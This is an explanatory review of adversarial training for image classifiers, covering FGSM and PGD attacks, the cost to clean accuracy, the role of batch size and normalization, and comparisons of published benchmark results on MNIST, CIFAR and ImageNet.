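# Adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy, and the role of batch size

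## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and batch size

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the model fail. Researchers developed it as a defence, and classifiers trained this way resist small malicious changes to their inputs much better than ordinary ones do. They usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, but under some conditions they make fewer. Some researchers have reported such gains while training with very large batches, in which tens of thousands of images contribute to each update of the model. It is less clear what causes the gains and whether they grow with batch size.

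### Small changes, large errors

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, every value in the image can change by up to 8 at the same time. Some papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.03.

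A classifier therefore has two scores. Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ widely. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It reached 99.2% clean accuracy but 6.4% accuracy under a simple attack with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

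A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so the model scored 70% only because the attack was weak.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear model how changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and sums the results into a score, and suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.1 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.1 from every input with a negative one. Every change now pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

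$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n = 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1000 = 1.0,$$

where m is the average weight size and n the number of inputs. Random changes of plus or minus 0.1 would mostly cancel; with weights of equal size they would typically shift the score by about 0.03. The attacker's shift also grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one of them stays at 0.1.

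Deep networks are not linear, so the example is better treated as an illustration than as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the example's assumption that a network behaves linearly near an input. It found that ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and that the network was more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

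### FGSM and PGD

The linear argument does lead to a cheap attack that works. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Training a network already involves computing a gradient, a list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. FGSM computes the slopes with respect to each pixel instead, keeps only their signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

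$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. With a budget of 0.25, this single step gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one long step with several short ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
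2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each pixel a small distance in the direction of its sign.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the edge of it (the "projection").
4. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though the restarts could have missed a rare point with much higher loss.

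At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images overfit to the narrow set of images that the single step produces. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, these networks did poorly on clean images and showed no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images.

Adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself. FGSM training needs two, and standard training needs one. The computations must run one after another, so adding processors does not remove the delay.

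### Three training losses

Much of the apparent disagreement over clean accuracy comes from studies that minimised different things. Writing δ for the change to the image and S for the set of changes that the budget allows, the three losses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard:}\quad & \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \\
\text{pure adversarial:}\quad & \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \\
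\text{mixed adversarial:}\quad & \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

𝔼 is the average over the data. In practice, FGSM or PGD approximates the inner maximum, and training then updates the weights as usual on the altered images.

Mądry and colleagues used the pure loss, a "min-max" problem in which the attack maximises the loss and training minimises it. Goodfellow and colleagues used the mixed loss with FGSM and α = 0.5, which weights clean and adversarial images equally. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) also weighted the two equally in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, explaining that their goal was clean accuracy rather than robustness.

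The pure loss still depends on clean images, because an unaltered image is one of the points within the budget. The worst-case loss can therefore never be lower than the clean loss, and reducing it far enough also reduces the clean loss. But a network may lack the capacity to reduce the worst-case loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every image to one class, although the same networks could learn to classify well from clean images. Under the mixed loss, half of the training signal goes directly to clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can therefore drop under the pure loss and rise under the mixed one.

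### Batches and batch normalization

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each update draws a batch of B training examples, averages their gradients, and moves the weights a short distance against the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L_i(w_t).$$

The factor η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

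Most of the networks in this literature also contain batch normalization. For each feature, a batch normalization layer subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages from training instead. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* that changing the number of images used to compute the batch mean and standard deviation changes the loss that training minimises. They kept this number at 32 per processor regardless of the total batch size. Mixed adversarial training raises a related problem because clean and adversarial images may have different statistics. Some later methods use split batch normalization, which has separate layers for each kind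 of image.

### Why engineers want large batches, and what they cost

Large batches can speed up training because more processors can work at the same time, each computing gradients for a share of the batch. Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training took 29 hours with a batch of 256 on 8 graphics processors, but only one hour with a batch of 8,192 on 256 processors, and accuracy was nearly the same.

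The drawback of a larger batch is that the network gets fewer weight updates in the same number of epochs. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so 90 epochs, a common length of training, amount to about 115.3 million image presentations. At a batch size of 1,024, that gives about 112,600 updates. At 98,304, which papers write as 96K, the network processes the same number of images but gets only about 1,170 updates, 96 times fewer.

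The obvious remedy is to take longer steps. Under the linear scaling rule, the learning rate is multiplied by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. If the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, one step k times as long on the combined batch ends up in nearly the same place. This approximation fails early in training, when the gradient changes fast, so Goyal and colleagues used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. At batch size 8,192, the error rate was 24.84% without warm-up and 23.74% with it, compared with 23.60% at batch size 256. Error began to rise beyond 8,192, and training diverged beyond 65,536.

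No known rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size works in every setting. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the random variation in each step constant, and found that this worked better on CIFAR-10 than the linear rule. On ImageNet, Goyal and colleagues found the square-root rule clearly worse than the linear rule, with 26.22% error at batch size 8,192. In recent language-model experiments, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate grew with the batch size raised to the power 0.56, close to a square root. Comparisons between batch sizes, in adversarial training as elsewhere, are only as reliable as the tuning at each size.

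A single learning rate has a further weakness, because layers differ enormously in how large a step they tolerate. You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, compared the size of each layer's weights with the size of its gradient in a version of AlexNet, an older image network. After one iteration the ratio was 5.76 for the weights of the first layer and 1,345 for those of a later one. Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling or LARS, gives each layer l its own rate:

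$$\lambda^{l} = \eta\,\frac{\lVert w^{l} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L(w^{l}) \rVert}.$$

In this formula, η is a small constant (0.001 in their AlexNet runs), and a global learning rate multiplies the result. Before weight decay and momentum are applied, every layer moves by the same fraction of its size, regardless of how large its gradient is. At batch size 8,192, LARS raised AlexNet's accuracy from 44.8% to 58.2%, close to the small-batch figure. ResNet-50 reached 72.3% at a batch size of 32K, compared with 73.0% at 256. Liu and colleagues used LARS for all their ImageNet runs, so the baseline in their comparisons already includes its benefit.

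### Too few updates, or sharp minima?

Large batches can still lose accuracy after all this, and researchers have offered two explanations.

Hoffer and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of large-batch training to its smaller number of updates. They observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a short run leaves them much closer to where they began. A residual network on CIFAR-10 scored 92.83% at batch 128 and 86.10% at batch 4,096. A larger learning rate brought the large-batch run to 89.30%, and computing the normalization statistics over groups of 128 images brought it to 90.50%. When they also trained for 32 times as many epochs, which made the number of updates equal, it reached 93.07%. This is strong evidence for their explanation, but training longer removes the savings from using large batches, since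 the longer run processes 32 times as many images.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed instead that large batches lead training into sharp minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small move raises the loss, and it is sharp if the loss rises steeply. On this account, the noise in small-batch gradients moves the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one, while large batches average the noise away. At a flat minimum, the slight mismatch between training and test data does little harm.

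The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in the steepest direction away from the minimum. If the weights move a small distance s in that direction, the loss rises by about half the eigenvalue times s². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if the eigenvalue is 100, and by about 0.005 if it is 1. The full Hessian for ResNet-50 would have some 600 trillion entries, so researchers find the top eigenvalue without writing the matrix out, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the steepest direction. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* and found larger eigenvalues at larger batch sizes. Critics object that rescaling a network's weights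 can change its sharpness without changing its outputs.

Keskar and colleagues trained every network until the loss stopped improving, which seems to answer the point about updates. A deep network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, still scored 63.08% with small batches and 57.81% with large ones. Hoffer and colleagues replied that test accuracy can keep improving long after the loss curves look flat, so a flat curve does not prove that the run was long enough. The two accounts overlap, because Hoffer and colleagues argue informally that weights need many updates to move far enough to reach a wide minimum.

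The term "generalization gap" can be confusing because it has two meanings. It usually means training accuracy minus test accuracy, but Keskar and colleagues use it for the test accuracy that a network loses when it moves from small batches to large. A network can lose test accuracy this way while the difference between its training and test accuracy stays the same. In the experiments by You and colleagues, AlexNet with batch normalization lost 2.2 points at batch 8,192 without LARS because it trained less well. The difference between its training and test losses was about the same as at batch 256.

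The broadest study on the question supports the first explanation, or at least a mundane one. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data and algorithm, tuning the learning rate separately at each batch size. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed to reach a given error, then helped less, and finally did not help at all. They found no evidence that large batches necessarily increase test error, and attributed many earlier disagreements to differences in tuning and computing budgets. They added that extra regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting) may become important at large batch sizes, and adversarial training can serve as such a technique.

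Both accounts are still in use. *Tula* (2026), a paper on distributed training, repeats the one about sharp minima and gradient noise. Work on language models relies more on the critical batch size, the point at which larger batches start to yield diminishing returns. By one definition, training at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of updates possible with any batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) connects this definition to its own.

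### Three questions to keep apart

Comparing two sets of runs at the same batch size, one with adversarial images and one without, can show whether adversarial training changes clean accuracy at that batch size and with that training loss.

Testing whether batch size changes adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy requires the same pair of runs, with and without adversarial training, at two or more batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned at each. A gain at batch size 98,304 does not show that large batches increase the gain unless it is compared with the gain at 1,024. In early work, Keskar and colleagues tried adversarial training as a remedy for the poorer generalization of large-batch training and saw no improvement.

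Studies of whether batch size changes robustness measure robust accuracy, and they need not train on adversarial images. Yao and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on unaltered images at batch sizes from 16 to 2,048 and then attacked them with FGSM.

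## The first experiments: gains on digits, losses on photographs

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the first paper on adversarial examples, reported that training on them could improve clean accuracy. Mixing adversarial examples into the training data brought a small network's error on the MNIST test set below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when the attack also altered the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. Each adversarial example required a slow optimisation, so the method was impractical until FGSM reduced the computation to a single gradient.

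### Fewer mistakes on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to train a maxout network that already used dropout. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With the mixed loss and a budget of 0.25, the network's clean error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000, about as much as chance could produce.

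A larger network gave better evidence that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy. With 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, the network overfitted slightly under standard training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs ended at 0.77% and a fifth at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%, or about 36 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The stopping rule may have contributed, because Goodfellow and colleagues now decided when to stop training by the error on adversarial validation images rather than clean ones. Still, the extra units raised the error under standard training and lowered it under adversarial training, as would be expected if adversarial training were an effective regularizer.

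The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did misclassify one, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Simpler regularizers did not reproduce these results. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images. An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, either stopped the network from fitting the training data or had no benefit.

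Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes labelled +1 and −1. FGSM finds the exact worst case for this model. It lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so pure adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

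The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an L1 penalty, but it is inside the loss function rather than added to it. Once the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin, the loss is close to zero and the penalty has little effect. The penalty persists for a model that cannot reach such margins, so adversarial training makes its underfitting worse. The 2014 paper therefore contained a reason to expect lower accuracy on harder data.

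Other researchers soon found gains on MNIST without updating the weights on any clean images. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (Nøkland, 2015) trained a network only on FGSM images with a budget of 0.08 and reached 0.78% clean error, compared with a published 1.40% for a similar network under standard training. The error on the clean training images still fell to zero. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) also updated its network only on altered images and reported better accuracy on the original test set.

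The first results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), training only on adversarial images lowered the clean accuracy of a network with dropout from 88.1% to 86.4%. With batch normalization added, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%. Nøkland got opposite results from the same convolutional network depending on how he prepared the images. Adversarial training reduced the error from 14.50% to 13.62% when he first removed the correlations between pixels, but raised it from 15.65% to 17.09% when he only rescaled the pixels.

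### A small loss on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, using Google's Inception v3 network. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, rather than away from the correct label. They drew a separate perturbation limit for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only to perturbations of that size.

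Each batch had m = 32 images, and adversarial versions replaced k of them. The loss was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}} L\right),$$

with λ = 0.3 and, in most runs, k = 16. Half of the images were then adversarial, but they carried only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight in the loss, compared with 50% in the MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues. The figure of 32 is also misleading as a batch size. Fifty machines each processed 32 images and updated the weights together, so every update used about 1,600 images.

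In the main comparison, clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Accuracy under the one-step attack at a budget of 8 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. A separate set of runs varied k, with these results for clean accuracy and for accuracy under the one-step attack at four budgets:

| Adversarial images per 32 (k) | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
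| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Kurakin and colleagues chose k = 16 as a compromise. Raising k above 16 added almost no accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Four adversarial images per 32 were enough for most of the improvement under attack.

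The 78.3% at k = 4 is not evidence of a gain, because sampling error with 50,000 validation images is about 0.4 points either way and the paper's own standard runs of the same network range from 78.2% to 78.4%. From k = 8 to k = 32, accuracy falls steadily and by much more than this variation. If λ stayed at 0.3 throughout, adversarial images had 47% of the weight at k = 24, close to the equal weighting that had helped on MNIST. On ImageNet, clean accuracy there was 1.1 points below standard training.

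Even at k = 16, the loss of clean accuracy is small enough that it can disappear when the baseline changes. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared the adversarially trained Inception v3 with a publicly available standard version, and both had a clean error of 22.0%.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer in both settings. On a small data set, where networks overfit, a regularizer reduces test error. The best ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so a regularizer could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. This explanation matches the earlier warning about underfitting, but Kurakin and colleagues offered it only as a possibility and did not vary the amount of data.

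### Label leaking and weak attacks

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with ordinary FGSM, its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8. The attack had failed, since it made the images easier for the network to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and applies one simple, predictable change to the image. A network that trains on many such images can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and also when it took several steps, probably because the changes were then more varied. They therefore recommended against measuring robustness with FGSM on the correct label. One alternative is to use the label that the network predicts.

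They also re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. Most of its gain under FGSM therefore did not come from leaking. Leaking also does not affect the clean-accuracy figures, which are measured on unaltered images.

The ImageNet results in the table come from an attack that does not use the correct label, so label leaking does not explain them. They still overstate the network's robustness. Against a multi-step version of the same attack with a budget of 16, the adversarially trained network scored 1.5% and the standard one 0.7%. Tramèr and colleagues raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% with only one gradient step, by using half of the budget for a random step and the other half for the gradient step.

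The random step helped because training had left the loss sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient at the image itself was a poor guide to where the loss was high. Training had reduced the loss partly by making the attack weaker, an effect known as gradient masking. The network had very little robustness to strong attacks, so gaining such robustness does not explain the 0.8-point drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet.

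### Larger losses on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used the pure loss and a much stronger attack, seven-step PGD with a budget of 8. They compared a narrow residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The accuracy of each on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
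| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. Under a 20-step attack, both PGD-trained networks classified a little under half of the images correctly, while the standard networks misclassified almost all of them. The networks trained on FGSM images lost about five points of clean accuracy and again showed label leaking, with higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images.

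Mądry and colleagues explained the role of capacity geometrically. In standard training, a fairly simple boundary may be enough to separate the training images by class, but robust training has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side, which can require a much more complicated boundary. A network that cannot represent such a boundary loses accuracy on clean images as it gains some robustness.

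The results for the two widths fit this explanation. Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points under standard training and by 7.9 points under PGD training. It raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points, so the extra capacity mainly recovered clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 points, which points the same way but is too small a change to be strong evidence.

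### Too many differences at once

The three best-known experiments differed in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Goodfellow and colleagues | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | MNIST | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 |
| Budget (255 scale) | 64 | varied, up to 16 | 8 |
| Training attack | FGSM | one step, least likely class | PGD, 7 steps |
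| Adversarial share of the loss | 50% | 23% | 100% |
| Network | maxout, 1,600 units per layer | Inception v3 | wide residual network |
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 98.9% | 78.4% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 99.2% | 77.6% | 87.3% |

The share of adversarial images is the only factor that controlled experiments have tested at several values, and only on ImageNet, where a larger share lowered clean accuracy. But the share alone does not determine whether adversarial training helps or hurts, since Nøkland gained accuracy on MNIST by training only on adversarial images.

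The size of the budget cannot explain the pattern by itself either, because the gain occurred with the largest budget. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, so a change of 64 leaves the digit easy to read. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding each pixel to black or white makes MNIST classifiers about as robust as adversarial training does. Such rounding doesn't work for photographs, and a change of 8 may damage the information in them more than a change of 64 does in a digit.

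Adversarial training does not always improve clean accuracy on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues used pure adversarial training on the dataset, with PGD and a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. Nøkland's networks had gained accuracy with a budget of 0.08, but he also used a weaker attack and a different kind of network, so the two results do not show which difference mattered.

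Kurakin and colleagues emphasised the amount of training data, and a later experiment partly supports them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data were scarce, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when data were plentiful. However, adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has fewer training images than MNIST, so the difficulty of classifying the images and the strength of the attack must matter too.

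Batch normalization is a further complication. Kurakin and colleagues put clean and adversarial images through the same normalization layers, while a later method, AdvProp, used separate layers for the two and raised ImageNet accuracy. None of the three teams tested whether batch size changed the result. Nøkland trained on MNIST in batches of 10 images and Kurakin and colleagues used about 1,600 on ImageNet, but their experiments differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of batch size.

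## How much accuracy robust image classifiers give up today

Early experiments measured the loss of clean accuracy in one or two adversarially trained networks at a time. Researchers have since published scores for well over a hundred such classifiers, so we can now estimate the typical loss.

The main record of those scores is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square, tries square patches at random and needs no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop while classifying,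 because these features often lead to gradient masking.

### The gap to a standard model

A RobustBench entry gives a model's clean accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored after standard training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for 186 entries published between 2018 and 2024. The measure is a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{robust}} - a_{\text{standard}}.$$

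Both terms are clean accuracies, so a gap of −8 means that the robust model misclassifies eight more unaltered images in every hundred. The difficulty lies in choosing the standard model. Bunzel used several reference points:

- the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, with and without models marked as using extra training data
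- the best standard model published up to the same year as the robust one
- a standard model with the same architecture, or a similar one where no score for the same architecture was available

The comparison covers four tracks. Three of them use the usual cap on each pixel value, which researchers call an l-infinity budget. The fourth uses an l2 budget, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads an l2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each value by only about 2.3 on the 255 scale. The l-infinity budget allows a change of 8 to all of them at once. These are the mean results, with gaps in percentage points:

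| Track and budget | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
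| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best standard model is a poor measure of adversarial training's effect. On ImageNet the best model is CoCa, at 91.0%, which was trained on billions of images and captions. It also tops the list meant to exclude models trained on extra data, so the filter evidently does not work well. Comparing models from the same year barely changes the gap, because standard models had reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 by 2019 and CoCa dates from 2022. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

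### Two apparent exceptions

Bunzel reports that two robust models beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 l2 track and one by 0.39 on ImageNet, but neither result shows that adversarial training raised clean accuracy.

The ImageNet model is almost certainly not robust at all. The last of the 30 entries in RobustBench's ImageNet list is an ordinary ResNet-50, included for reference, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is exactly 0.39 points above VanillaBench's ResNet-50 baseline of 76.13%. The average clean accuracy of all 30 entries is also exactly the 73.12% that Bunzel gives for the track. Without the undefended network, the mean matched gap on ImageNet grows from −8.5 to −8.8.

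The CIFAR-10 figure matches a WideResNet-70-16, a residual network with 70 layers, each 16 times the usual width. It was trained with extra photographs and has 95.74% clean accuracy. Bunzel had no score for this architecture under standard training, so he used the 95.34% score of a much smaller network, WideResNet-40-8. Two other robust networks compared with that same score also come out ahead, by 0.20 and 0.17 points. But a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, also much smaller than the robust networks, scores 96.0% in Bunzel's reference data, higher than all three. When the team behind the 95.74% network trained the same architecture with generated images instead of the extra photographs, it reached only 92.41%.

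### Which way the averages lean

Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have a stand-in of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the stand-ins probably understate the gap, because a larger network would usually score higher under standard training. The exact matches do show slightly larger gaps on both CIFAR-10 tracks.

On CIFAR-100 the error is larger and in the opposite direction, overstating the gap. Bunzel places a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a much harder task, a standard WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75%. The same wrong baseline exactly explains the largest gap on the track, 34.48 points. RobustBench lists six WideResNet-70-16 models on CIFAR-100. If all six received the CIFAR-10 baseline, replacing it with 80.75% would shrink the mean gap from 17.5 points to about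 15.2. The mean of 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

For ImageNet, Bunzel took many baselines from the original weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, rather than newer weights from an improved training recipe. The newer weights are more accurate, so using them would widen the gap. The older recipe is arguably fairer for judging robust ResNet-50s from 2019 and 2020, but less so for later models whose designers tuned the training more heavily. Bunzel also counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although several of the robust models have modified input layers and one is a mixture of two networks.

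Extra data make the gap look smaller, because about 26% of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models and 24% of the CIFAR-100 models had additional training data, while the matched baselines generally did not. Generated images also raise doubt about the robust scores. *Rethinking RobustBench* found that they resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on the full generated set.

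An average over all years, however, overstates how much accuracy a recent model gives up. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, trained with generated images, reaches 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below the standard baseline for the same network, less than half the average gap. The smallest matched gap on CIFAR-100 is 6.9 points.

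The entries also competed on robust accuracy, so their designers had little reason to give up robustness for a few more points of clean accuracy. The averages therefore show how much clean accuracy is lost in highly robust models, not in adversarially trained models generally. The robust scores can also change. VanillaBench lists its most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench's model list gives the same network 73.10%, probably because someone found a stronger attack.

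### One recipe, five budgets

A cleaner way to measure the cost is to train the same network with and without adversarial images and change nothing else. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this with pure adversarial training at five budgets. Every run lasted 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. The results for ResNet-18, including those on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were:

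| Training budget (255 scale) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, budget 8 | CIFAR-100 clean | Tiny-ImageNet clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 7.1% | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 18.0% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 26.8% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 31.3% | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Clean accuracy fell with each increase in the budget on all three data sets. At a budget of 8, it fell by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. These drops are larger than the leaderboard averages, which include larger networks and models trained with extra data. A WideResNet-28-10 lost 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.1 on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 1, the drop on Tiny-ImageNet was only 0.2 points, which could be chance, but even there adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy.

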